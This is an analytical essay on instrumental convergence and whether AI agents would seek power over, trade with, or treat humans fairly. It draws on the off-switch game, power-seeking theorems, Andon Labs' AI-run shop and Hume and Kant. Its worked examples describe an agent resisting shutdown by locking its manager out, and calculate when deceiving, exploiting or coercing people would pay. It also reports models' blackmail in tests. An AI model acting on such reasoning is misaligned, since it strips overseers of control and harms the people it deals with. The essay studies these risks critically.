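Omohundro often uses the example of a robot that wants only to play good chess. It can't play when it is off, so it has a reason to keep people from switching it off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that a nine-year-old nephew easily understood this, though adults at some lectures stood up and screamed. According to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the robot would also benefit from more computing power, and from money for chess books and tutors. It might spread copies of itself so that losing one would matter less.

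Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the general claim that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals. For example, survival and resources help an agent count sand, cure a disease or make paperclips. Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People with all sorts of aims file tax returns without having an urge to, because not filing would get them into trouble that interferes with those aims.

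Software may have even more reason to keep its goals unchanged than to survive, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops, as long as another carries on with the same goal. But some philosophers doubt that an agent has to guard its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent can abandon a goal without being irrational. In an online discussion of that paper, one commenter replied that developers may well build AIs that guard their goals anyway, since people are roughly like that and current AIs seem to be a bit like that.

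Even a modest goal could lead an agent to want unlimited resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can count them again, inspect them, and build better inspection equipment. Each check makes it slightly surer that it has succeeded, so it never has a reason to stop if it has nothing better to do.

People can get in the way of such an agent, and they use things it could use. Bostrom writes, "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with us for years because that is the best way to get more digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying us, it would stop cooperating at once.

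### What interfering is worth

Suppose the wholesaler's agent is about to redesign the delivery network. It values finishing the job at 100 and leaving it unfinished at 0. There is a 20 percent chance that the manager will stop it. The agent could lock her out of the system first, but the time and effort would lower the value of the outcome by 5.

Suppose finishing a job is worth 100 to an agent, there is a 20 percent chance that a person will stop the job, and locking her out would use up 5 of that value. If the agent leaves her access alone, it can expect 0.8 × 100 = 80. If it locks her out, it gets 100 − 5 = 95, a gain of 15. In general, the gain from locking her out is the chance that she stops the job, times the job's value, minus the value used up in locking her out. If the chance were below 5 percent, the agent would do better to leave her alone, even if it didn't care about her at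 all.

If the agent also cares about her wishes, so that overriding her counts as a loss of 30, locking her out brings only 65 and the agent leaves her access alone. Any weight above 15 would be enough here, but a fixed weight protects her only while the stakes are limited. If the new network were worth 1,000, the agent would gain 195 by interfering, and a weight of 30 would not stop it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that shares the human's goals but is uncertain what they are. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off.

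Suppose the wholesaler's agent is like this robot. It thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the new network is what the company wants, which would be worth 100. It sees a 20 percent chance that the network would do harm, worth −100, perhaps by cutting off village shops that the company has promised to supply. The manager knows which is true and will stop the job only if it is harmful. If the agent waits for her, it can expect 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. If it locks her out, it can expect 80 − 20 − 5 = 55.

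The agent now loses 25 by interfering, even though the chance that she stops the job is still 20 percent. In the first calculation, the agent assumed she was as likely to stop a good plan as a bad one, but here she stops only plans that the agent itself would want to avoid. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always chooses correctly, the robot never gains by disabling its off switch. If the robot also thinks its action could turn out either good or bad, it does strictly better by waiting for the human's decision.

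Real managers make mistakes. If ours is wrong 10 percent of the time, waiting is worth 70, still more than 55. If she is wrong more than 25 percent of the time, the agent does better to lock her out. The more confident the agent is, the fewer mistakes it tolerates. If it is 99 percent sure that the company wants the network, it will wait only if she is right more than 94 percent of the time. Locking someone out can be sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But an agent that is wrongly confident will treat a competent adult the same way. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise found that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

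Developers can't simply make an agent doubt everything, because it would be of little use. The game also assumes that the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision about the switch. If the wholesaler's agent could learn this from the manager's email, it might treat her as a ward by locking her out, reading the email and deciding for itself.

The proof's biggest limitation is that it covers only agents that already want what people want. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake learns nothing about the value of paperclips when someone tries to switch it off.

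### Atoms and ants

An agent can do terrible harm without having any reason to interfere with people. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* quotes Yudkowsky's remark that an AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something ...". Taken literally, this is a weak motive, because all the people alive weigh about 400 million tonnes, less than a twentieth of what the world's coal mines produce in a year. An agent would have much more use for our land, water and energy. A machine that covered the world's farmland with solar panels would starve us even if it never considered us.

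A common comparison is between humans and ants on a building site. The builders pour the foundations according to the plans, and any ants underneath die, though the builders have nothing against them. If the house had been planned 20 meters away, those ants would have lived. But an exterminator is looking for ants and will follow them if they move.

Unlike ants, people would notice what was happening and try to stop it. People defending their farmland could become obstacles, and an indifferent machine would then have a reason to act against them.

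The more powerful a machine is, the less likely people are to stop it, and the easier it is for the machine to stop them. A machine that nobody could hinder would have no reason to fight us, but it would also have no reason to avoid harming us if it gave our welfare no weight.

Even a tiny weight on human welfare could then decide whether a machine spares us. Less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light reaches the Earth. A machine that could collect the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving us our share, and would do so if it cared about us even slightly. But a machine built on Earth would find its first resources here, and sparing us at that stage might mean giving up much more.

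### What the theorem proves

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) used mathematics to address the objection that people expect machines to seek power only because they imagine them as human. They studied agents that move between a limited number of situations, each with its own reward. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

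For example, suppose an agent can end up in any of four states and stay there forever. One is "off", and the other three are rooms it can reach only by staying on. We assign four different rewards to the states in all 24 possible ways. An agent that wants the highest average reward in the long run will head for the state with the highest reward. That state is "off" in six of the 24 cases, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other 18. It does so because the highest reward is in a room it must stay on to reach, not because it fears death.

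Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with the right symmetries, for any set of rewards, at least half of the ways of assigning them favor the side with more options. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised this to at least three-quarters for a case like the one above. It suggests that in the video game Pac-Man, where the player has thousands of possible futures, perhaps only one assignment in a million would make it best to die immediately.

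The theorem assumes that the agent plays perfectly and always knows which state it is in. It also counts every assignment of rewards equally, although, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, designers try to choose good ones. The shutdown result applies to agents that maximize their long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and said they didn't yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower anyone else.

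In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) tests this kind of counting by imagining Dreamland, a set of 30 sealed rooms in which the agent can only count sheep. If Dreamland replaces "off" in our example, it contains the best state in 30 cases out of 33, so by the same reasoning most agents would go there and no longer interfere with us. If that is right, the shutdown problem is easy to solve. If a sensible agent would instead see that the 30 rooms are much the same as being off, we can't predict much about what it will do from the number of states.

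Thorstad also doubts that an agent's values could easily have been rearranged. If someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, it isn't just luck that the numbers aren't reversed. As with the counts of possible minds, we need to know what training favors.

### When is power worth the trouble?

Something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but doesn't intend to pursue it, because pursuing it would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible shouldn't stop to develop advanced technology, because that would delay the milk.

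Turner and colleagues mention an older example from Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, in which a machine turns the planet and everyone on it into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Even a machine whose only goal was the proof would have to weigh the extra computing power against the time and risk of seizing a planet.

Gallow also examined the argument mathematically, by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, with randomly chosen desires. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is seizing resources. In more complicated choices, Gallow found that Sia would tend to leave less to chance, keep the same desires, and choose acts that allow more choices later. Gallow found no general tendency to survive or gather resources.

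This result depends heavily on what we mean by random desires. Sia may have arbitrary preferences about every detail of the world, including whether to calculate pi or dismantle a city. Developers, by contrast, mostly train agents to finish tasks, and an agent that wants to finish something next month usually has to be running then. Gallow's argument is a good reason not to infer a takeover from rationality alone, but it is less reassuring about agents trained to complete long projects.

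Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the claim that they will. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, we should often expect it to prefer having more options. But we can't always tell which of two positions gives it more power. An agent that is happy with most outcomes wants protection against the few terrible ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants the ability to bring about the few it likes. The prediction works best for an agent with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, since that would let it get nearly anything it might want. When an agent has many powerful rivals and grabbing power is risky, we can predict much less from the argument.

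When one agent gains power, others don't always lose it. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so meek that they would accept any topping anyone suggested, so each has complete power over the pizza. Conflict begins when they want different toppings and won't give way.

An agent might still stop short of causing a catastrophe. Thorstad wants money but wouldn't rob a bank even if it were certain to work, because other things matter too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to nation-states, which seek power without necessarily wiping out all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about people in other countries. Both comparisons apply only if the agent has some concern for others.

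### Do real models have a single goal?

*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the argument as follows. Developers train a model on many different tasks, and gaining power helps with all of them. The model therefore learns to seek power in general, and eventually does so in the real world at our expense.

Amodei objects that this argument about incentives is too vague to be treated as proof. It assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, but Anthropic's researchers have found models to be "vastly more psychologically complex". In his view, as in the persona selection model, post-training mostly selects among human-like motives that a model already has. He adds that post-training can teach a model *how* to do its work instead of leaving it to find any means that succeeds.

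This fits the evidence on personas, but it doesn't rule out the mechanism Amodei describes. Later versions of o3 more often chose whatever they judged their grader to want, a strategy that helps with nearly every training task. But pleasing a grader is very different from seeking power over people, and nobody has shown that one leads to the other.

Amodei does have a more moderate worry. Models develop all sorts of strange behavior that their developers didn't want, including blackmail in tests. Some of this behavior will be focused and persistent, and some of it will be destructive. In a very capable model, the combination could be catastrophic, whatever the cause. For example, a model might:

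- imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction;
- decide that humanity deserves extinction for how it treats animals;
- conclude that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players;
- simply have a power-hungry personality, like a person who enjoys being an evil mastermind.

These models wouldn't need to work out that power serves their goals, so the worry is harder to dismiss with objections to instrumental convergence. But it is also vaguer, because it establishes only that something could go badly wrong, not how likely that is. Amodei thinks the risk is real but rejects the idea that disaster is inevitable, or even that we can show from first principles that it is probable.

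### The case for expecting extinction

In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, says we should expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. MIRI sees no reason for AI to stop at the human level. For example, AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, went from knowing nothing about it to surpassing every human player in three days. MIRI expects superintelligent machines to pursue goals, and expects those goals to be the wrong ones.

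*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which contains the longer version of the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a mind to succeed also trains it to want things, as a chess program in effect wants to protect its queen. They think the resulting machine would have strange purposes and little use for people, and that humans fighting it would be like a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. If they are right about this gap in strength, the machine would have a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, and Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts the most about agents in that position.

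Kraus replies that three things remain uncertain: how hard alignment is, whether a hostile machine would win, and what will happen before anyone builds one. The last of these seems to me the most important. ​

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that methods tested on AIs too weak to kill everyone may fail on the first one that can, just as tests on Earth may not reveal how a spacecraft will fare near Mars. Kraus questions this sharp divide, arguing that if AI improves gradually, weaker systems will make clumsy attempts that people can catch and study, and developers can use each generation to help make the next one safer.

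A hostile machine might also face tighter security, constant monitoring, and billions of other AI agents that don't want it to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that those agents might cooperate with each other and exclude us, since we wouldn't know how to keep them on our side. Kraus's reply shows that extinction follows only if several uncertain claims are all true, though it doesn't show that we would be safe. Gradual progress helps only if it is slow enough for people to act on what they learn.

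### When people become obstacles

An agent has reason to act against people when all of these conditions hold:

- It wants something that they might prevent, and their objections don't change what it wants.
- It expects to be able to stop them, at a lower cost than the loss it would otherwise risk.
- It gives their wishes too little weight to tip the balance, and accepts no firm limit on what it may do to them.
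- It has no better way to get what it wants, such as persuading them or trading with them.

Even then, it may not need to do anything drastic. If the new delivery network will be finished on Monday, the agent only has to keep the manager out for the weekend. A goal with no end is more dangerous. If people have a 1 percent chance of stopping a project each week, they are more likely than not to stop it within a year and a half. An agent that wants the project to continue forever therefore has reason to make sure nobody can ever interfere, and killing everyone would be one way to do that. The wholesaler would be safer asking its agent to cut this month's costs than telling it to keep costs as low as possible forever.

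## When would an agent use humans or trade with them?

An agent that gives no weight to people's interests may still keep them around, and even pay them, as long as they provide something that would be harder to get another way. For example, if it needs a manager's signature on Monday, it has a good reason not to lock her out on Friday. How well this protects people depends on how long they have something to offer and whether the agent finds it easier to pay them than to force them.

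### What people have to offer

The wholesaler's agent can order leeks but can't lift a crate. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses, faced the same problem with a shop it opened in San Francisco in April 2026. The company gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. Luna watches the shop through security cameras, but people have to greet the customers and restock the shelves (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, Axios, 2026).

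An agent with plenty of money may still need a person to sign for it, because people have legal standing. When an AI hires someone, no legal system recognizes the AI as a person, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). Luna claimed to have signed the shop's lease, but the law required a human notary, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. People at Andon Labs had signed it, and they also helped with the permits, SFist (2026) reports.

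Customers may trust a person more readily than a screen. A blog post in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, says the two employees can "create warmth in the space that I can't replicate". The post is weak evidence of what Luna's model computes about its staff, but the observation is sensible for an agent running a shop.

Staff also know things that an agent has missed. Andon Labs runs a café in Stockholm with an agent called Mona, which ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and the baristas pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches.

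An agent depends on people most for keeping its computers running. The computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, which in turn require power stations, chip factories and mines. An AI that got rid of everyone next week would soon lose its power supply. One helpful person could provide a signature, but keeping the computers running takes a large part of the world economy.

### Why the need may not last

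These needs could disappear at different times. Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities* describes a laboratory that repairs people's pipes, heating and wiring for free. The repairers wear sensors that record video of their work, which the laboratory uses to train robots. If this succeeds, the recorded repairs will help robots replace the repairers.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, guesses that complete replacement is zero years away for a vending machine business, two for something like Walmart and five for health care. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports these figures from a conference where Petersson urged large companies to let an AI run a shadow copy of their business. They are rough guesses from someone who builds such systems, and the eggs are a reason to doubt the shorter ones.

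An agent will probably need humans for upkeep longer than for any other technical task, since a robot that can mend a pipe still can't build the factory it came from. It could need them for legal standing even longer, because that depends on what courts accept, not on what machines can do. But any willing person can provide a signature, so this need protects hardly anyone in particular.

An agent that expects to need people for only a few more years also has a reason to shorten the wait.

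### Hired by an agent

The most literal example of AIs employing people is RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026 where AI agents can advertise jobs and pay people to do them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent that can hire a person in theory gains all of that person's physical abilities, such as driving a car or moving a heavy object.

Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, reports the website founder's acknowledgment that people who run or use agents still post most of the listings. A job in Budapest paid $70 for two hours of holding a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". An artist had placed the advertisement to try out the site. Another job, in Porto, paid €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes, with no reason given.

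*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings from the end of May, nearly all from RentAHuman. Only 72 listings labeled the employer as an agent or bot, while 676 labeled it as human, and outsiders can't check these labels. About half the jobs required action in the physical world, and 31 percent asked for proof of identity.

Of the listings labelled as an agent's, 75 percent included requests for workers to act in the physical world, prove their location or submit to repeated checks, compared with 55 percent of the other listings. But the agents' listings came from only 20 account names, and YeckehZaare chose the comparison after seeing the data, so the hypothesis that agents request these things more often still needs testing on new listings.

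Workers on RentAHuman have little bargaining power. The site advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but YeckehZaare's searches, which may have missed some listings, found fewer than a thousand job listings, and employers had already canceled over half of those. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. Many of the profiles are probably idle, but an employer on such a site rarely has to offer more than the lowest pay someone will accept.

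Andon Labs' agents come closer to being real bosses. When the company's café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made the offers, according to Lichtenberg. The café later passed an inspection by Sweden's labor authorities. In San Francisco, the agent Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day, then got one of its two employees to come in at the last minute.

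Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissing the employee, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson thinks a human boss would have acted much sooner. News outlets made the events sound more dramatic in August, when they reported that Luna had become the first AI to fire a human.

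A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows that by December Luna was running on Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models. Luna's staff have guaranteed pay and a human employer, so the shop is not evidence of how an agent would treat workers without those protections.

### Chips and repairs

Economists usually argue that people could still be hired even if machines eventually did every job better. Their argument rests on comparative advantage, an idea that David Ricardo made famous in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the gains depend on what each gives up to do a job.

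Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 computer chips or 50 repairs, while a mechanic can make one chip or two repairs. The AI is 100 times as fast at making chips and 25 times as fast at repairs. But for each repair, the AI gives up two chips it could have made, while the mechanic gives up only half a chip.

They agree on a price of one chip per repair. In an hour the mechanic makes two repairs and receives two chips, twice what she could have made alone. The AI would have needed 144 seconds for those repairs. It uses that time to make four chips instead, pays her two and keeps two. Any price between half a chip and two chips per repair would leave both better off than working alone.

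The AI gains from hiring her, but only a little. It needs 72 seconds to make the two chips it pays her, so hiring her saves it 72 seconds. If it spends longer than that finding her, explaining the job and checking the result, it is better off doing the repairs itself. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* makes this objection to the economics writer Noah Smith, who thinks most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI surpassed them at everything. It adds that people may do worse work with the same materials. For example, nobody would want a human surgeon if an AI surgeon saved more patients.

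A reader defending Smith answered that AI surgeons might be too expensive. If every AI is doing something as valuable as developing fusion power, hiring one to operate on a knee would cost a fortune. This argument holds as long as AIs are scarce. But in our example the AIs make chips, so they may not stay scarce for long.

### What it costs to feed a mechanic

Comparative advantage guarantees the mechanic something to sell. It doesn't guarantee that she can live on the proceeds.

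Suppose the energy it takes to feed her for an hour could run an AI for 12 minutes instead. The AI would make ten repairs in that time, while she makes two in her hour, so the energy's owner gets five times as many repairs by running the AI as by feeding her. Her hour of work is worth at most four chips to the AI's owner, but the AI could make 20 chips with the energy that feeds her, so she can't outbid the machine for it. The theorem still holds, and she is still relatively better at repairs, but she can't earn enough to eat.

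This result depends on whether energy or AIs are in shorter supply. If there is plenty of energy but few AIs, feeding the mechanic takes nothing away from the AIs, and she keeps her job. If more AIs can always be built and energy is the limit, she competes with them for energy.

Smith accepts that the owners of AIs could bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food, but he expects most governments to prevent this by taxing the owners or limiting how much energy AIs use. They may well do so, but people would then be relying on politics to keep them alive, as *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* replies, and no theorem about trade can predict who will win a political fight.

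### Taking instead of paying

Ricardo's argument compares trading with being left alone. It leaves out a third option, in which the stronger side takes what the weaker side has. If the AI wants the land under the mechanic's workshop and nobody can stop it, the price of repairs won't affect whether it takes the land.

The same problem applies to the hope that a powerful machine would leave us the tiny share of sunlight that reaches the Earth because it could easily spare that much. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77, which is about the same fraction of a $170 billion fortune. He can spare the money, but that doesn't give him a reason to hand it over. We could offer our work in exchange for the light, but a self-interested machine would accept only if our work were worth more to it than what it could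 do with the light.

### Would we trade with ants?

People who expect machines to ignore or destroy us often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), an AI researcher, thinks they misunderstand the reason, which is that we can't tell ants what we want or that we would pay for it. Ants could do a lot for us, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, carrying glue to cracks, watching for smoke inside walls or staying out of our kitchens, and we can't get any of this by stepping on them.

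Grace estimates that an ant colony could clean a small cafeteria for $5 a day, while human cleaners charge around $35 an hour. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and she adds $2 because they might want more than bare subsistence. A colony that can strip a small carcass in three weeks moves about 70 grams a day, and the crumbs on the cafeteria's floor might weigh 50 grams.

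Grace argues that the usual comparison of humans to ants fails because an AI can talk to us. It might think thoughts we could never follow, but a bargain doesn't require sharing all of them. An offer like "Go over there and we won't kill you" would be worth a lot to an ant. Builders about to pour concrete over an anthill might be glad to give the ants a day's notice if the ants could understand it and leave.

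Language alone might not be enough for trade. Grace notes that ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes ago, and an ant that knew the word "smoke" might still not understand why anyone wanted to hear about it. We could be similarly bad at following some of a machine's instructions. Grace also concedes a more serious difference. Ants can do many things that we can't, but machines may eventually be able to do every useful thing that we can. Grace cautiously concludes that we shouldn't expect to become useless so easily, even if machines take all power from us.

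### Horses, hens and colonists

Horses are a harder case for this view than ants, because people could communicate with them well enough to get a day's work done. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull carts as well as before, but a tractor did the work for less than the cost of their feed. Unlike horses, people can learn new trades, own shares in a tractor company and vote. As long as the mechanic keeps those advantages, they would help her too.

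A creature can be useful and still be treated badly. There are more than 20 billion chickens in the world because people want eggs and meat, and many of them spend their lives in cages. Their usefulness gives a farmer a reason to care about their comfort only where it affects the yield. A machine that needed human labor might likewise want many humans to exist but care about their welfare only where it affected their work.

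Chickens can't bargain, but people who could bargain have often fared badly too. European colonists in North America bought furs and deerskins from Native Americans for generations, and for a time wampum, a kind of shell bead, was legal money in Massachusetts. The colonists traded for what was hard to get by force, but they took most of the continent's land when they were strong enough, sometimes from people they had traded with. Slave owners could give detailed orders to the people they enslaved, and used that ability to extract more work.

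Communication makes trade possible, as Grace says, but it also makes threats possible. An agent without scruples will choose whichever takes less effort and risk.

### Three ways to get a repair

A bargain between an agent and a person can be fair, exploitative or manipulative, and the price alone won't always tell us which.

In a *fair exchange*, both sides understand what they are agreeing to, either could reasonably refuse, and both get a decent share of the gain. The mechanic who sells repairs for a chip each, and could go back to making her own chips tomorrow, has a fair deal. But the agent may not regard her as an equal. It may pay her honestly for years and think of her only as a source of repairs, which is part of what Kant's rule about using people forbids.

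*Exploitation* means taking unfair advantage of someone's weak position. Suppose the agent buys every workbench in town, so the mechanic can no longer make chips for herself, and then offers her a tenth of a chip per repair. She accepts because she would otherwise get nothing. The agent has told no lies, but she now earns a fifth of a chip an hour instead of the whole chip she used to make.

*Manipulation* gets someone's agreement by interfering with their judgment, so they can willingly accept a bargain that leaves them worse off. The agent might leave the mechanic her workbench but falsely convince her that it is about to catch fire. If she then accepts a quarter of a chip per repair, she earns half a chip an hour, less than she would have made by ignoring the agent.

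It can be hard to tell manipulation from carelessness. SFist reports that Luna did not mention in job interviews that an AI would be the employees' only boss. Applicants would want to know that, but Luna also forgot its own attendance policy, so the omission may have been careless.

### What pays as power grows

Two repairs are worth 4 chips to the agent. At the fair price, it gains 2 chips for every hour the mechanic works. It gains 3.5 by manipulating her and 3.8 by exploiting her, before subtracting the cost of the workbenches. A purely self-interested agent will be fair only if manipulating or exploiting her has some further disadvantage.

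While the agent is weak, the mechanic it relies on can respond to a lie by leaving, warning her friends or going to court. Suppose she discovers a lie after 100 hours on average and then never deals with the agent again, and that lying earns the agent 350 chips in total. If it will need her for another 1,000 hours, honesty earns it 2,000 chips, so it does better to be honest. If it will need her for only 150 more hours, honesty earns 300 and it does better to lie. Its dependence on her may be temporary, so it may not always have this incentive to be honest.

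Greater power makes it easier for an agent to manipulate and exploit people. An agent that understands people better can deceive them for longer, and one that owns more of the economy leaves them fewer alternatives. It would probably exploit people who had few alternatives and manipulate those who had more, since it doesn't need to fool someone who has no choice. With enough power, it could stop bargaining and use force. It would then get all four chips' worth of repairs, minus the cost of guarding and feeding the mechanic. Once a robot did the repairs for less, the agent would have no reason to deal with her at all.

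Fair treatment should last longest where an agent needs people to volunteer what they know. A guard can force a barista to carry eggs to the oven, but the agent also needs the barista to warn it that the eggs will explode, and a barista who hated the agent could keep quiet.

Competition between agents would also help the mechanic. If several agents of similar strength needed repairs, they would bid against each other and push the price up toward two chips. She could also leave an agent that lied to her and work for another. Competition would not protect her if the agents agreed to keep her wages down. Legal rights could expose even a strong agent to penalties for force and fraud, provided that the courts could still enforce a judgment against it.

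## On what grounds could an agent treat humans as equals?

An agent that treats people fairly only while a court can punish it has not accepted them as equals. In *Of Justice*, a chapter of his 1751 book, David Hume doubted that anyone could expect more from a much stronger being. He imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. In his view, the "laws of humanity" would require us to be gentle with them, but we wouldn't owe them justice. They would have no property or rights that we had to respect, and only our kindness would protect them.

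If machines become much more capable than people, we could be in the position of those creatures.

### Fair terms between equals

Hume believed that people have rules of justice because the rules are useful, and he looked for situations in which the rules would be useless. Nobody needs to own the air, because there is plenty for everyone. After a shipwreck, survivors seize whatever keeps them afloat without asking whose it is. If all people cared about others as much as themselves, they wouldn't need fences or contracts. Property rules are useful in the ordinary case between these extremes, where goods are limited and people are somewhat selfish.

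Both sides also have to benefit from the rules. A farmer who leaves his neighbor's sheep alone gives up some mutton, but his own sheep are safer. If the neighbor could never take anything from him, he would gain nothing by holding back. *Hume on Resentment* points out that the weak creatures are still rational, so they can obey, hand over their possessions and resent their position. But they have no part in the conventions that create rights. Likewise, the manager could argue with a far stronger agent and feel wronged by it, yet have no claim that it needed to respect.

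Hume thought that humans do have this much power over animals. He added that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans had tempted them to imagine that they had the same power there, and to abandon humanity as well as justice. So the strong may overestimate their advantage, and the weak can't rely on them to be gentle.

The same chapter contains a more hopeful observation, that people keep following rules of justice out of habit, without thinking each time about why the rules are useful. An agent that learned to be fair while it was weak, or from human writing, might stay fair after it no longer had to. But a habit can fade if later training rewards breaking it.

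### A rule that ignores strength

Kant, in *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, gave a reason for respecting others that doesn't depend on what they could do to us. He held that the things we want have value only because somebody wants them, but that a rational being "exists as an end in itself". I have to think of my own existence this way. Every other rational being thinks the same of itself, on the same grounds, so the value can't belong only to me. From this he derived the rule against using anyone merely as a means.

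Reasoning alone may not compel a machine to accept this argument, but a machine could also learn the rule from its training. To apply the rule to the manager, it would have to recognize that she sets her own purposes and can agree or refuse to take part in someone else's, whether or not it thinks she is clever.

A machine that accepted Kant's rule could still question whether it covers us. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is an open question whether the rule covers every human, including embryos and people in a permanent vegetative state, or only beings who can set goals and pursue them rationally. Some animals, such as chimpanzees and dolphins, might also qualify. Kant drew a single line between persons and things, as most of us do with each other. If a machine likewise treated rationality as a threshold, ordinary adults would pass. But if it treated rationality as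 a matter of degree, it might see us much as we see chimpanzees.

A more awkward problem is that Kant's argument starts from how the agent regards its own existence. Developers would like an AI agent to be comfortable with being switched off or erased. Such an agent may not regard its own existence as an end in itself. If it doesn't, it couldn't reason from its own case to ours, and its developers would have to teach it respect for people directly.

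An agent could also do terrible harm without using anyone merely as a means. A machine that covered the world's farmland with solar panels would do such harm as a side effect. For cases like this we need the other half of Kant's rule, which says to treat people as ends. Kant took this to include helping them achieve their own aims, as far as we can.

The golden rule, that we should treat others as we would like them to treat us, would be a poor substitute. Kant objected that many people would gladly go without help if that excused them from helping anyone else. A machine that needed nothing from us could likewise follow the rule and still let us starve.

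### Wolves among the monkeys

Even an agent with no respect for persons might find it better to live with us than to fight us. One argument for this comes from biology. In Ethiopia, wolves wander among gelada monkeys and leave the young ones alone, although they would be easy prey. Zoologists think the monkeys help the wolves find rodents and the wolves keep other predators away. Humans protect bees because they pollinate crops, swim away from jellyfish instead of exterminating them, and rarely think about plankton.

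The argument's conclusion is that beings with conflicting aims usually end up cooperating, avoiding each other or ignoring each other, and that misaligned AI probably would too. Destroying an opponent tends to get harder as it goes on, because desperate groups fight back and the last survivors are the hardest to find. Greater ability would make it easier for a machine to wipe us out, but also easier to avoid us or work with us.

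This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that a conflict of aims must end in extermination, but it is much weaker as a forecast. Like the arguments from the number of possible minds, it counts cases without showing which ones resemble ours. Swimmers can avoid jellyfish because they don't need the whole sea. A machine that wanted our land and electricity would be more like the people in Britain who exterminated the wolves that ate their sheep. Being ignored isn't always safe either, since people who clear a rainforest for pasture kill animals they have no interest in. And even a machine that looked after us might not treat us as equals, just as beekeepers look after their bees but decide for them where the hive goes.

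### Rights for machines

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) base a legal proposal on the case for cooperation. They start from the fact that an AI system is currently the property of the company that made it. If the system pursues aims of its own, the company has every reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the police and courts would support the company. A capable AI that expects this has reason to attack first, and people who expect an attack have even more reason to shut it down.

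They model this as a game in which humans and an AI each decide whether to attack or keep the peace. For humans, "attack" includes switching the AI off. The payoffs are made-up numbers that stand for how much each side gets of what it wants. As a remedy, they propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can.

| Humans | AI | Without rights | With rights |
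|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attacks | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Attack | Keeps the peace | Humans 5,000, AI 0 | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Keep the peace | Attacks | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | Humans 0, AI 5,000 |
| Keep the peace | Keeps the peace | 3,000 each | More than 5,000 each |

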